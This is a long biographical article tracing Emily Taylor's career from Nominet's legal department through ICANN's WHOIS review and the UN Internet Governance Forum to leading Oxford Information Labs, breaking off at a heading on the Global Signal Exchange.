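# The career of Emily Taylor, from Nominet lawyer to chief executive of Oxford Information Labs

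## Legal training and the Nominet years, 1995 to 2009

Emily Taylor is a British lawyer and internet policy specialist who runs Oxford Information Labs, a software, research and consultancy company. She is also chief executive of the Global Signal Exchange, through which organisations share data on suspected scams, and edits the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, according to the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's speaker biography *Emily Taylor*. She joined Nominet, the company that runs .uk internet names, in 2000 as its first in-house lawyer and left in 2009 as a director.

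Computers find one another on the internet by numerical address. The domain name system (DNS) turns names that people can remember, such as example.co.uk, into those numbers. Each ending, such as .uk, has a registry, a single organisation that keeps the master list of names. Nominet is the registry for .uk. Most customers register names through a registrar, a company that deals with the registry on their behalf, and the first person to ask for an available name usually gets it. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit body, coordinates the system worldwide, but registries for country endings largely write their own rules. A public lookup service called WHOIS shows who registered a name.

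At Nominet, Taylor worked on two legal problems that these arrangements create. Under a first come, first served rule, a stranger can register the name a company trades under, and an open WHOIS can show a private person's home address to anyone who looks it up.

### From Classics to trade marks

Taylor read Classics at Jesus College, Cambridge. She then spent a couple of years acting, long enough to find out that it was the wrong career, she said in *Leaders of Tech Q&A*, a 2023 interview with auDA, the body that runs Australia's .au names. She spoke of getting a law degree next. Her 2016 CV, which ICANN hosts, lists more specific qualifications: the Common Professional Exam, a conversion course for graduates in other subjects, which she passed at South Bank University in 1994, and the Legal Practice Course, which she took at the College of Law in London in 1995, with distinction.

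Her first legal job was six months as a paralegal at the London firm Goodman Derrick, where she helped on libel cases involving the politicians Jonathan Aitken and Peter Bottomley. In September 1996 she began her training at McKenna & Co, now CMS Cameron McKenna. She qualified as a solicitor in 1998 and joined the firm's intellectual property department, specialising in copyright and trade mark litigation. She picks out two cases in her CV, one between Elvis Presley's estate and a souvenir business called Elvisly Yours, and the other over the trade marks for Bach flower remedies. Both were about who may control a name in trade, as are most domain name disputes.

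In March 1999 she moved to Manches & Co, a commercial firm in Oxford. One of its clients was Nominet, which she described in the auDA interview as "a new startup that nobody understood". She helped manage Nominet's trade mark and domain name disputes for about a year, then went to work for Nominet itself.

Taylor's CV lists her as Nominet's company lawyer from 2000 to 2002, manager of the legal department from 2002 to 2005, and Director of Legal and Policy from 2005 to 2009. From 2002 she was also company secretary, the officer who looks after a company's statutory records and board business. Shorter biographies give only the director's title. Chatham House's *Emily Taylor* applies it to the whole of 2000 to 2009, and ICANNWiki's *Emily Taylor* dates it from April 2000 to December 2009. The CV is the better guide because it alone separates the posts, and a company seldom makes its first lawyer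 a director on arrival. As director she also represented Nominet abroad, at ICANN and the United Nations. In 2009, the year she left, she completed an MBA at the Open University.

### The Dispute Resolution Service

The Dispute Resolution Service (DRS), Nominet's procedure for settling disputes over .uk names without going to court, opened in September 2001. *Emily Taylor* (SCL, 2008), an interview for the Society for Computers and Law, credits her with designing and implementing it, as does her own CV. The Centre for Effective Dispute Resolution, a London mediation body, gave her department an award in 2004.

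A shop that finds a stranger holding its trading name under .co.uk can complain to Nominet. It has to show that it has rights in the name and that the name, in the stranger's hands, is an "abusive registration". Out-Law's *Nominet rules prevent findings of abusive domain name registrations being re-heard* quotes Nominet's policy, under which a registration is abusive if the holder took unfair advantage of the complainant's rights, or unfairly harmed them, when registering or acquiring the name. Later use of the name that does either also makes the registration abusive, even if it was innocent at first.

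The holder can respond, and if they do, a mediator tries to bring the two sides to an agreement. Nominet had two mediators in 2008, and Taylor put their success rate at 50%. The complainant pays nothing unless mediation fails or the holder doesn't respond. The complainant may then pay for an expert to decide the case, under the procedure in Nominet's *DRS Experts List 2022* (2024). The fee in 2008 was £750. The expert, from a panel of about 40 lawyers and non-lawyers, worked from written submissions and could order the holder to give up the name.

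Senior experts then check the decision. At the time of the 2006–07 consultation, they did this after publication, according to SCL's *Domain Disputes Changes*. Now a member of the review group reads each fully reasoned decision in draft and sends comments to the expert before publication. Members of the same group sit on the panels that hear appeals.

Taylor told SCL that the service handled 50 to 100 cases a month, compared with about 100,000 new registrations and a similar number of renewals. That is at most one complaint for every thousand new names. She argued that the stakes were higher than the number of cases suggests, because losing a domain name can be catastrophic for a business.

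In 2008, Taylor most wanted to fix the handling of undefended cases. She said complainants got very angry at having to pay £750 to resolve a dispute that the other side could not be bothered to contest. Out-Law's *Nominet changes fail to cut primary cost of domain name dispute* reported that 52% of cases were undefended. If half of the rest settled in mediation, only about a quarter of all complaints would have needed an expert to weigh arguments from both sides.

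Nominet's consultation on changes ran from 2006 to February 2007 and drew a record 128 responses, including a coordinated one from people who trade in domain names. Out-Law reported that Nominet originally planned to resolve every unopposed complaint automatically in the complainant's favour. Respondents saw that a person with no real claim could file complaints in bulk and take the names of any owners who failed to reply in time. Taylor compared this to a denial of service attack, in which an attacker floods a computer with requests. Nominet gave way and adopted a version in which an expert still looks at each undefended complaint. The complainant pays £200, and the expert certifies that the complainant has shown both rights and abusive registration, without giving written reasons. Critics told Out-Law that the £550 saving missed the point, since the larger expense was preparing the complaint,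 which takes lawyers' fees and management time.

The rules left room for argument about how final a decision was, and the argument reached the High Court in 2012, three years after Taylor left. Michael Toth had registered emirates.co.uk in 2002, and the airline Emirates complained in 2008, according to SCL's *Nominet DRS Procedure Scrutinised* (2012). Toth won at first, but an appeal panel reversed the decision and ordered him to transfer the name. He then asked the courts to declare that his registration had not been abusive. The DRS policy gave him some support, because it states that the procedure does not prevent either side from submitting the dispute to a court. He argued that a DRS decision became binding only if neither party started court proceedings within ten days. The Patents County Court agreed that a court could hear the issue afresh.

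Mr Justice Mann overturned that ruling, mainly because "abusive registration" exists only within the DRS. Nobody could sue over it before the scheme existed, and it matters only once somebody complains, when the rules leave the question to the expert. He also thought that Toth's reading produced a one-sided result. A holder who expected a complaint could go to court first, and Nominet would have to suspend any DRS case that followed, but the complainant could not likewise ask a court for a declaration. A second round before a judge would also defeat the purpose of a scheme meant to be cheap and quick.

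Toth's best argument relied on material outside the contract: a 1999 recommendation by the World Intellectual Property Organization that procedures of this kind should not shut people out of the courts, and the rules for some other endings, which allow court action afterwards. Mann answered that nobody could expect a person registering a .uk name to know this background, and that it would not have changed his reading anyway. Claims for trade mark infringement or passing off can still go to court. But the ruling made the service more valuable to complainants and put holders at some disadvantage, because someone who loses before an appeal panel cannot ask a judge whether the panel was wrong about abuse. Nominet still runs the service, and published an updated list of its senior experts, *Expert review group 2026* (2026), in July of that year.

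### The WHOIS opt-out

Taylor also lists among her achievements the WHOIS opt-out that Nominet offered individuals who do not trade. It is reasonable for a business with a website to have its name and address made public, because a customer with a grievance needs to know whom to pursue. A person who registers a name for a family site or a blog has no customers, and the address is usually their home.

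Individuals who did not use a domain name for business could opt to have their address left out of the public WHOIS result, though Nominet still held it. Traders did not have this option. The distinction could be a little hard to apply, since a hobby site with a few advertisements could fall on either side, but it meant Nominet did not have to choose between publishing everybody's details and publishing nobody's. In her CV, Taylor calls the opt-out an internationally recognised success. She faced the conflict between privacy and accountability again when she chaired ICANN's review of WHOIS.

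### The fight over Nominet's board

Nominet belongs to its members, most of them companies in the domain name business. Taylor told SCL that there were 100 members in 1996, when it was as if everyone knew each other, but 3,000 by 2008, with far less engagement. Cowley (2010), then Nominet's chief executive, put the usual turnout in members' votes at about 16%. A small organised group can win board seats at that turnout, and the management was worried about the domainers, who buy up generic names to sell at a profit. Taylor was friendlier to them in public, and in June 2008 she called their business entirely legitimate and described their growing involvement in Nominet as a positive.

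At the annual meeting in May 2008, Nominet's executive asked members for the power to appoint two extra directors without their approval, as The Register reported in *Mandelson's dept mulls UK internet power grab*. Lesley Cowley, the chief executive, said that without this power Nominet was "vulnerable to capture". Opponents said that the appointees would outnumber the elected directors. The proposal fell short of the 75% needed to change the constitution. At the same meeting, members elected Jim Davies, a domain name lawyer who wanted lower prices and whose candidacy the executive had opposed.

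The government became involved that autumn. Officials of the Department for Business, Enterprise and Regulatory Reform (BERR) met Nominet on 8 September, and on 15 October David Hendon, a senior civil servant there, wrote to Nominet's chairman, Bob Gilbert. Hendon asked how Gilbert would convince ministers that Nominet's existing relationship with the government was appropriate, and remarked that many countries regarded their country-code domain as a national asset. He also suggested an independent review of how Nominet was run, and Nominet announced one in response.

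Meanwhile the board upheld two complaints against Davies. The first was that he had a conflict of interest, because he had acted as a solicitor for one large member against another. The second concerned a statement he had given to a court. Neylon (2008) reproduced the board's account in *More Nominet Jigs and Reels*. Davies maintained that he had disclosed everything he needed to. In an open letter, which The Register published as *Rebel Nominet director calls for the heads of Chairman and CEO* (2008), he wrote that Gilbert had approved his declaration of interests in June, and he called on Gilbert and Cowley to resign. Angus Hanton, another non-executive director, backed the call and left the board over what he saw as the mishandling of a staff disciplinary case.

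Cowley stayed, and in The Register's *Nominet top brass reject resignation call* (2008) she denied that anyone within Nominet had approached BERR for help after Davies's election. She said she knew who had called in the government but would not identify them. Her denial became the centre of Taylor's dispute with the company.

Davies resigned in January 2009, and Gilbert accused him of making false allegations as he left, in a statement that Neylon (2009) reprinted in *Nominet Statement On Board Activity*. Professor Bob Garratt led the governance review. In February 2010 Nominet's members accepted a new constitution that lets the board choose three directors, subject to the members' approval. This was meant to prevent capture by a determined group, according to CircleID's *Nominet passes governance test with flying colours* (2010). The management got its appointed directors, but had to accept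 a vote by members that its 2008 proposal would not have required. Parliament also passed a law that allows the government to take over .uk if the registry appears to be in danger of capture.

### Resignation, tribunal and the released emails

Taylor resigned in 2009 and took Nominet to an employment tribunal. In 2011 the tribunal found that Nominet had constructively dismissed her, as Murphy (2012) reported in *“Whistleblower” accuses Nominet of trying to dodge freedom of information law*, on the trade news site Domain Incite. The law treats a resignation as constructive dismissal if the employer committed a fundamental breach of the employment contract and the employee resigned at least partly in response, as Judge Keith explained in an unrelated appeal, *A Wainwright v Cennox PLC*. Murphy wrote that Taylor had filed a grievance against colleagues, who then grew to distrust her.

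Nominet also lost on disability discrimination, and the tribunal awarded her compensation, Channel 4 News reported. She had complained that the company used her disability to remove her from mailing lists and company correspondence. The first reports of the case appeared in August 2012, after legal restrictions were lifted, according to the BBC's *FOI, fear and personal emails for public business*.

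The tribunal documents reopened the question of who had called in the government. Taylor argued that Nominet had approached BERR first, to discuss "Plan G". Murphy, who covered the documents for The Register, wrote that the tribunal "seemed to agree" with her, whereas he reported the dismissal finding without qualification.

In September 2012 Taylor gave journalists copies of emails from the autumn of 2008. In one, dated 8 October, Geoff Smith, a BERR official, wrote from his personal account to the personal account of Martin Boyle, Nominet's senior policy adviser. Smith thanked Boyle for his mark-up of the draft letter to Nominet and for "the additional point by Emily". He warned that the letter would fail if it read like a Nominet position paper on the department's letterhead, and said how wonderful it felt to work "free from fear of FOI". The Freedom of Information Act (FOI) lets people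 in Britain request official documents, including emails. Hendon's letter went out a week later. In an email of 31 October, Boyle predicted a request under the Act and suggested that officials might do "a bit of pruning" of their messages. Murphy found no evidence that they deleted any.

Murphy cautioned that all this assumed the emails were genuine. When the BBC asked, Nominet and the business department did not dispute them, but both declined to comment on individual emails. The department said that its staff had to use official accounts for official correspondence. The Information Commissioner's Office had said in 2011 that the Act can cover messages about official business in private accounts, so the precaution may not have worked. Taylor also gave her documents to Nominet's local MP, Andrew Smith, who referred the matter to the head of the civil service. She alleged an "inappropriately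 close relationship" between officials and the company, though the tribunal made no such finding.

Nominet denied that it had instigated the government's request for a review. It said that two major organisations, an internet provider and a trade body, had contacted BERR before Nominet and the government discussed the matter. Taylor replied that the two were BT and the Confederation of British Industry, and that they had contacted BERR because she and other Nominet executives had asked them to.

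The email of 8 October shows a Nominet adviser helping to edit a letter that the company would soon present as the government's own initiative. That is awkward for Nominet, but it does not settle whether the company asked for the letter. Nominet's statement and Taylor's reply could both be true if BT and the CBI made the first contact because Nominet's executives had prompted them to. In that case, Taylor was one of the people who brought the government in. The "additional point by Emily" fits this account, since it suggests that she contributed to the draft.

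Taylor later said her complaint was about what Nominet told its members. In 2013 she joined a discussion on Acorn Domains, a forum for domain traders, that a user named Lucien had started under the title *Former Director of Policy, Emily Taylor joins in the ‘bottom-up’ debate*. She wrote that Nominet had forced her out because she had raised concerns about the handling of the governance review and about statements denying that the company had called in the government. Her account goes further than press reports of the judgment, which attribute her departure to a grievance and the distrust that followed, though the grievance may well have included those concerns. She also wrote that she was proud of some of her work at Nominet and not proud of other things, without saying which.

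## Work in ICANN and the UN Internet Governance Forum

Taylor came to international policy through a 2004 meeting of registries belonging to CENTR, the Council for European National Top Level Domain Registries. Markus Kummer, who led the secretariat of a UN working group on internet governance, told the registries that the UN had started to discuss the management of domain names and encouraged them to get involved. Taylor told auDA that she then went to preparatory meetings in Geneva and, in 2005, to the World Summit on the Information Society in Tunis.

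The fiercest argument at the summit was over the root zone, the file at the top of the DNS that records which computers answer for each ending, such as .uk. ICANN coordinated it, but the US government had to authorise changes. Jyoti Panday, in a critical history for the Centre for Internet & Society in India, writes that China, Brazil and Pakistan opposed American control. In June 2005 the US announced that it would keep its role. The European Union called for a new model of cooperation in September, then backed down after a strongly worded letter from Washington. Governments left the arrangement in place, and the US undertook not to interfere with other countries' endings. They also asked the UN Secretary-General to convene a new body, the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), to continue the debate. Registries had a direct interest in the outcome, since .uk works only while its entry in the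 root zone is correct.

CENTR's members elected Taylor to their board as a non-executive director in 2005, according to SCL. She gives her term as 2005 to 2006 in her CV but as 2004 to 2005 in a later profile for ICANN's registrars' group. The CV fits the date SCL published only three years after the election.

Taylor also says in her CV that she negotiated an exchange of letters between Nominet and ICANN in 2006, ending eight years of deadlock. ICANN (2006) announced the exchange on 30 June and published the letters. ICANN said it would keep the .uk entry accurate and change it when Nominet asked. Nominet said it would run .uk securely and provide a WHOIS service. Both accepted that policy for a country's domain should normally be made in that country. Nominet offered US$85,000 towards ICANN's costs for the first year, "purely on a voluntary basis", and neither side took on any legal liability.

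By Taylor's count, Nominet and ICANN had failed to agree for eight years by 2006, which was as long as ICANN had existed. ICANN dates its own efforts to document its relations with country registries from 2000. It introduced a lighter form of agreement in February 2006, and Nominet was the seventh registry in two months to settle with ICANN. Taylor can still be credited with the negotiation, but much of the compromise came from ICANN, which had stopped insisting on detailed contracts. The two chief executives, Paul Twomey and Lesley Cowley, signed the agreement, and neither mentions Taylor.

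### The IGF and its advisory group

The IGF is a yearly UN meeting where governments, companies, technical bodies and civil society discuss internet policy without making binding decisions. The Multistakeholder Advisory Group (MAG) advises the UN Secretary-General on the IGF's programme and schedule. It builds the programme from sessions that participants propose, so its power lies in deciding what gets discussed. The Internet Governance Forum's *IGF MAG Renewal 2026* explains that members serve in a personal capacity, though the UN expects them to have links with the groups they come from.

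Kofi Annan appointed the 47 members of the first advisory group on 17 May 2006. The United Nations' *Secretary-General Establishes Advisory Group to Assist Him in Convening Internet Governance Forum* (2006) lists Taylor as Nominet's Director of Legal and Policy, and she was the only member based in Britain. The group had less than six months to prepare the forum's first meeting, which opened in Athens on 30 October. About 600 people came, and Taylor remembers the group's members moving the chairs around for the main sessions.

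According to Panday, civil society groups wanted the forum to produce recommendations, while Nominet and other technical bodies opposed giving it a role in developing policy. Nominet was also an early donor to the IGF's secretariat, which depended on voluntary contributions. Panday objects that most of the MAG's non-governmental members had direct ties to ICANN and the organisations around it, although governments had created the forum partly because many of them did not accept ICANN's legitimacy. Taylor's appointment is an example of these ties. She defended including such members to auDA, arguing that the people who actually manage the DNS needed to be part of the conversation.

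In 2008 she told SCL that she took part because she wanted to bring the benefits of the internet to everybody, when 5 billion people were not yet online, and because she felt honoured to be asked. Her main reason was that she believed Britain had something special to offer, as it was good at keeping in touch with users and at running discussions that included all sides. Some other countries, she said, leaned towards "command and control". In her view the long row over ICANN had been hugely damaging for the IGF, but people were now more interested in cheap access and good practice. Her interviewer pointed out that she kept saying "we" although she sat on the MAG as an individual. She answered that it was a team effort, and that she worked closely with members of parliament and with BERR, the department whose letter to Nominet caused much trouble that autumn.

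Taylor led the development of a British offshoot, the UK IGF, according to her CV. It held an open meeting in London on 11 July 2008 to decide what British participants wanted to say at that year's IGF in Hyderabad. She also devised the Best Practice Challenge, a competition for projects that improved security, access, diversity or openness online. Entries in 2008 included work on copyright protection. She planned to present a workshop on best practice with France, Finland and Brazil at the Hyderabad meeting. She co-moderated the main session there on critical internet resources, the forum's term for matters such as the root zone, and did so again in 2011.

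Taylor left the MAG in 2012. The UN renewed the group on 25 April that year, when 33 of its 56 members were new (CircleID, 2012), and she is not in the Internet Governance Forum's *Multistakeholder Advisory Group* list for that year. Chatham House also gives her term as 2006 to 2012. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance wrongly described her as a "current member" in a biography for a 2026 event. She is not on the forum's list for 2026, or on its list for 2025, when the UN chose members from among people who had served before. Her biography on the 2025 IGF schedule correctly states that she "served on" the group.

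### The WHOIS Review Team

Her largest job at ICANN began in 2010, the year after she left Nominet. In 2009 ICANN had signed the Affirmation of Commitments with the US Department of Commerce. For generic endings such as .com, ICANN promised to maintain "timely, unrestricted and public access to accurate and complete WHOIS information", subject to applicable laws, and to have a team of volunteers review the subject at least every three years. Those laws included privacy law, so the agreement contained the same conflict between public access and privacy that Taylor had dealt with in Nominet's WHOIS opt-out.

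The first team had to judge whether ICANN's policy was effective, met the legitimate needs of law enforcement and promoted consumer trust. Rod Beckstrom, ICANN's chief executive, and Heather Dryden, who chaired its committee of governments, chose the members. ICANN's *WHOIS Policy Review Team Final Report* (2012) lists sixteen people who served at some point, with Taylor as chair and Kathy Kleiman, from the registries for generic domain endings, as vice-chair. The other members included a registrar, a business user, a British law enforcement representative and two independent experts. Taylor came from the country registries, which write their own WHOIS rules, and this may have made the others more willing to accept her.

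The team worked for eighteen months. It held calls every fortnight, nearly all open to observers, and took comments at every ICANN meeting in 2011. It sent a questionnaire to law enforcement agencies and hired researchers to study consumers in several countries. The researchers filmed people trying to find out who owned a website. The vast majority of consumers did not know that WHOIS existed, and many could not make sense of the results. For .com, which had more than 100 million names, the central registry gave only the registrar's name and a link, so users had to find the registrar's site and search again.

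ICANN assured the members that it had the policy they were supposed to review, but they could not find any document of that name and had to piece the rules together from its contracts with registries and more than 900 registrars.

To assess the accuracy of the records, the team relied on a study that ICANN had commissioned in 2009–10 from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. NORC passed a record in full only if the postal address was deliverable, the name could be linked to the address, and the registrant confirmed in an interview that everything was correct. Only 23% of records passed. More than 20% fell into the two worst groups, "substantial failure" and "full failure". In a full failure, the address was undeliverable and NORC could not find the registrant, whose name was missing, plainly false or impossible to link to the address.

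Not all of the 77% of records were false. More than half lay between the extremes, and a genuine registrant whom the researchers could not interview did not count as a full pass. WHOIS also could not handle scripts such as Arabic or Cyrillic, and NORC identified contact details from registrations in those scripts as a major cause of apparent inaccuracy. The worst fifth is the more useful figure, and it was still high.

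ICANN's existing remedy was to have registrars remind their customers once a year to check their details. Nobody followed up on the reminders, many customers took them for spam, and the team concluded that no one knew whether they worked.

The team made 16 recommendations. On accuracy, it asked ICANN to halve the number of records in the two worst groups within twelve months and again in the next twelve, which would have cut them from just over 20% of the total to about 5%. It also asked ICANN to publish its progress every year and to write penalties into its contracts, up to cancelling a domain name or ending a registrar's accreditation. The team considered checking details at registration but left open how ICANN should improve the records.

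The report was more critical of ICANN's management. The compliance department, which enforces the contracts, had too few staff and too little money, and the team struggled to get basic figures on its staffing and budget. The team recommended that ICANN appoint a senior executive with no other duties to run the department, reporting to a Board committee that excluded anyone from the regulated industry. It also recommended that ICANN publish the department's staffing and spending every year. ICANN depends on income from the registries and registrars it has to police, and many of them saw WHOIS as a cost that brought in no revenue.

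The team's most careful compromise concerned privacy. Many registrants already used a privacy service, which shows the customer's name with substitute contact details, or a proxy service, which registers the domain name on the customer's behalf and shows only its own details. Dissidents, religious minorities and companies preparing a product launch had good reasons to use these services, but fraudsters used them too. ICANN had no clear rules for either service, so the team proposed regulating them, possibly through accreditation, with set procedures for passing on messages and revealing a customer's identity. The team also recommended a single written WHOIS policy, one website for looking up every generic domain name, and a standard for records in non-Latin scripts.

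In an article first written for the news site Dot Nxt, Taylor recalls "palpable" tension among the members at the start and unanimous support for the report at the end (Oxford Information Labs, 2013). By then the members no longer included Kim von Arx, who had represented non-commercial users. He resigned in October 2011, two months before the draft came out, and the report names no replacement. His constituency did send comments, arguing that people would give registrars more accurate details if they could keep them private.

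### ICANN's response

The team delivered its final report on 11 May 2012 and asked for a detailed plan within three months. The Board instead opened another public consultation, the third on the team's work in less than a year. Taylor wrote that it was "as if the Board were looking for a different answer".

In September the Board received a paper called "WHOIS: Blind Men and an Elephant" from ICANN's Security and Stability Advisory Committee, a group of technical experts. The committee proposed to re-examine WHOIS from the beginning, and in its November decision the Board set up an expert group to do that. Taylor thought that a casual reader of the decision would conclude that the Board did not intend to carry out her team's recommendations. She pointed out that the security and stability review team had reported a month after hers, and that by October the Board had ordered staff to implement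 all 28 of that team's recommendations. Steve Metalitz, a lawyer for intellectual property owners, read the WHOIS decision as "tear up, start over".

ICANN's directors told Taylor that they could not be more supportive, and the chair assured her that "the strongest test will be in our actions". ICANN also recruited a senior executive to work only on WHOIS, and its chief executive said publicly that he meant to fix the problem. Taylor welcomed both, but her team had recommended a different appointment, an independent head of compliance.

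She was defending her own work, and the Board had a reasonable case. Her own team had called the WHOIS system broken, and it makes sense to decide what a directory is for before spending heavily on its accuracy. But several of the recommendations did not depend on that decision. ICANN could have published the compliance department's budget without it, and a record with a false name and a defunct address is useless for any purpose. She also criticized the compliance department, writing that its head seemed unaware that the NORC study existed.

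Taylor expected further resistance from the industry. ICANN makes policy for generic domain endings through its Generic Names Supporting Organization, whose structure, she argued, effectively gave registries and registrars a veto. Registrars worked on thin margins and had little use for WHOIS, so they had good reason to resist paying for improvements.

### Later work at ICANN

From 2013 Taylor was a director of Netistrar, an ICANN-accredited registrar. In a 2014 statement of interests she declared that she was also a shareholder and would primarily represent a registrar in policy work, but that she had interests in brand protection, free expression and privacy as well. She was then in a working group on translating WHOIS records between scripts, so at least that part of her team's agenda had reached ICANN's policy process within about two years.

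According to Chatham House, Taylor was an independent evaluator for ICANN's programme of new domain endings in 2012 and 2013. One of her panels checked whether a proposed ending looked too much like another, and a second dealt with place names. Her CV also lists a third panel, on applicants who claimed priority on behalf of a community.

Chatham House also lists her as a member, from 2018, of ICANN's emergency policy process on registration data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect that year and was hard to reconcile with publishing individuals' names and addresses. The new policy kept most personal details out of public WHOIS results, which went much further than the opt-out Taylor had designed for .uk.

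### *Net Effects*

In 2024 Taylor and six co-authors assessed what the IGF had achieved, mainly since 2016, in *Net Effects* (Caeiro, Zsiboracs and colleagues, 2024). The UN was due to decide in 2025 whether to renew the forum's mandate. The DNS Research Federation, which Taylor heads, published the study, and Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned and funded it, according to the Oxford Internet Institute (2024).

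The researchers interviewed 48 people, 58% of them from the Global South, and used AI to search more than 1,500 IGF documents for recurring themes. They credit the forum with direct influence on internet exchange points, where networks connect to one another locally instead of sending traffic abroad. Africa had barely 12 working exchanges in 2007 and 53 in 2023. They also point to special licences for community-owned networks in Argentina, Bolivia and Mexico, and to the 162 national and regional forums active in 2023. They say the IGF only contributed to other developments. For example, they argue that years of discussion there softened opinions about the American role in the root zone, which made it easier for the US to give up that role.

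The interviews are weak evidence of the forum's value. Of the respondents, 93% rated their support for renewing the mandate at 4 or 5 out of 5. But the researchers looked for people who had attended at least two IGFs or had led work in internet governance, and gave priority to current and former MAG members and other leaders. People who had tried the forum once and found it useless had little chance of being asked. The researchers also set out to document the forum's "positive impact" rather than to test whether it had any.

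The figures for African exchanges come from outside that circle, but they do not show how much of the growth the IGF caused. Internet use in Africa rose steeply over the same years, and some exchanges would surely have opened anyway. Comparing countries that took an active part in the forum with similar ones that did not would have been more persuasive. Several of the experts warned the researchers that concrete impact would be hard to demonstrate.

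Taylor had helped plan the IGF's meetings for its first six years. Her co-author Chris Buckridge was also close to the forum, and the UN appointed him to the 2025 MAG, whose members it drew from former participants. Such people know how the forum works and whom to ask, but they are not well placed to conclude that it has failed. The study was useful to the department that paid for it, and the UK government's *Contribution on Research into the UN Internet Governance Forum (IGF)* brought it to the attention of a working group at the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecommunications agency.

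Caeiro and colleagues found that the IGF's agenda could become crowded with overlapping sessions and that other institutions too often ignored its conclusions. They proposed giving those conclusions more political weight.

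## Leading Oxford Information Labs and the organisations it set up

Taylor runs Oxford Information Labs (OXIL), but she did not found it. Companies House, the UK company register, dates the company from 28 August 2002, the year she became manager of Nominet's legal department. It began as Taylor Smith Ltd and took its present name in October 2005. Its first directors were two computer consultants, Lucien Taylor and James Gellately-Smith; Gellately-Smith left in 2004. The website of Netistrar, a sister company, and Oxford Information Labs' *About the Global Signal Exchange* both call Lucien Taylor the founder. Companies House lists Emily Taylor as a director from 16 December 2009, the year she left Nominet. Her biography on OXIL's website calls her a founder of the "ICANN accredited registrar, Oxford Information Labs Limited", which seems to confuse OXIL with Netistrar.

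Taylor presumably became chief executive between about 2012 and about 2018. Her biographies do not date the appointment, and the register lists only directorships. The Internet Governance Forum's *Taylor, Emily* describes her as a consultant and an OXIL director, and it probably dates from about 2012 because it mentions the evaluation of new domain endings. Netistrar's website called her chief executive by about 2018.

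### From accessible websites to cyber intelligence

When Taylor joined, OXIL was a software business that specialised in websites accessible to people with visual impairments or cognitive difficulties. Its clients included public bodies and a major British broadcaster. This was presumably the BBC, for which Mark Robertshaw, an OXIL director since 2008, worked on a text-to-speech system.

The company's engineers had also worked on the Dispute Resolution Service that Emily Taylor designed at Nominet. According to Netistrar, Robertshaw was the architect of its case-management software, and Lucien Taylor designed the original workflow, which supported more than 100 live cases at different stages. The service opened eleven months before the company was founded, so either this work began independently of the company or the system was built after the first cases had come in.

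After Taylor joined the board, OXIL did more research on the domain name industry. In 2011 she and the consultancy InterConnect Communications wrote a study of DNSSEC for Ofcom, the UK communications regulator. DNSSEC is a system of digital signatures that lets a computer check that nobody has tampered with an answer from the DNS. Oxford Information Labs lists the study among its publications. In her profile for ICANN's registrars' group, Taylor also lists studies for ICANN of the domain markets in Latin America and the Middle East. She is lead author of a yearly report on domain names in non-Latin scripts for UNESCO and EURid, the registry for .eu. Robertshaw looks after the report's database.

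Oxford Information Labs now describes itself as a "Cyber Intelligence Consultancy", and much of its recent work is for or about governments. Taylor works with Chatham House to train Cabinet Office and Foreign Office officials in cybersecurity.

Chatham House states in its biography of Taylor that her team regularly advises government, "including the UK's AI and quantum standards strategy". Technical standards are agreed specifications that let products from different makers work together. The biography names no department, document or recommendation, and credits the team rather than Taylor personally. The research body that OXIL set up in 2021 likewise mentions "strategic reports for the UK Government" without giving their titles. Taylor's academic papers on standards are separate from this work and don't show what she told officials. The claim is believable because the department that commissioned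 *Net Effects*, the study of the IGF, is also responsible for policy on AI and quantum technology, but one sentence in a biography is not enough to judge whether the advice changed anything.

### Netistrar and the DNS Research Federation

The first offshoot was a commercial registrar, Netistrar, which Emily Taylor, Lucien Taylor, Robertshaw and Andrew Bennett founded with OXIL in 2013. ICANN was about to expand the market from a small number of domain endings to more than 1,000, and Netistrar planned to sell names at trade prices to resellers, hosting companies and other businesses. Bennett, who had managed domains at the large registrar 123Reg, became chief executive. Emily Taylor took charge of legal work and compliance, which included keeping Netistrar within its contracts with ICANN. A year earlier, her WHOIS team had criticised ICANN for enforcing its contracts with registrars too weakly.

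The second offshoot was a non-profit, the DNS Research Federation (DNSRF), which the two Taylors and Robertshaw set up in September 2021 with Emily Taylor as chief executive. She told auDA that through her work with think tanks and universities she had noticed that leading courses had "almost forgotten about this space". Students of international relations and social science no longer learned about the DNS or internet standards, although some would go on to make policy that affected both. She wanted the federation to stimulate academic research, give researchers data and get them involved in standards work.

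In the DNS Research Federation's *About us*, Lucien Taylor complains that information about the DNS is fragmented and sometimes poor, and that some companies guard it closely or sell data they obtained by dubious methods. OXIL adapted more than 20 years' worth of its own software to build DAP.live, a platform for analysing and sharing such data free of charge. The federation also commissioned papers from researchers at University College London, American University in Washington and the University of San Andrés in Buenos Aires.

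The DNSRF's founders wanted a "neutral body" that big brands, technology companies and public safety agencies would all trust. That was hard to reconcile with its staffing. OXIL lent the people who ran it, and they also owned or managed a registrar and advised some of the largest companies in the industry. The DNSRF was closer to a consultancy's research department than to an independent institute, though this does not make its research wrong.

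By 2023 Taylor's interest had moved towards fraud. She was working with the American registry company Verisign and officials from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration to help revive the Dynamic Coalition on DNS Issues, one of the voluntary groups that work between the IGF's yearly meetings. The industry had spent years defining "DNS abuse", because the definition determines what registries and registrars must act on. Taylor argued that internet users do not care whether a scam fits the definition. The DNSRF's consumer research suggested that people of every age and level of education fell victim to scams, and that they all blamed themselves.

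The DNS Research Federation (DNSRF) closed in 2025, at least in name, but the company behind it did not. In *A Note of Thanks and a Look Forward*, the DNSRF announced its "sunsetting" after four years and said that its papers would move to OXIL's website. Endole's *Global Signal Exchange*, a commercial copy of the register, shows that the company changed its name to Global Signal Exchange Ltd on 31 March 2025 and dropped the "Ltd" on 11 April.

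Oxford Information Labs Research, which trades as OXIL Research, is a different company, incorporated on 2 June 2025 according to Companies House. OXIL calls it its non-profit research arm, and now lists *Net Effects*, which the DNSRF published, among its own research. So the Global Signal Exchange is the DNSRF's legal successor, but the DNSRF's research has passed to OXIL and, in practice, to the new company. Emily Taylor is chief executive of both non-profits, although Endole links only one of the exchange's three directors, Lucien Taylor, to OXIL Research.

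### How the Global Signal Exchange works

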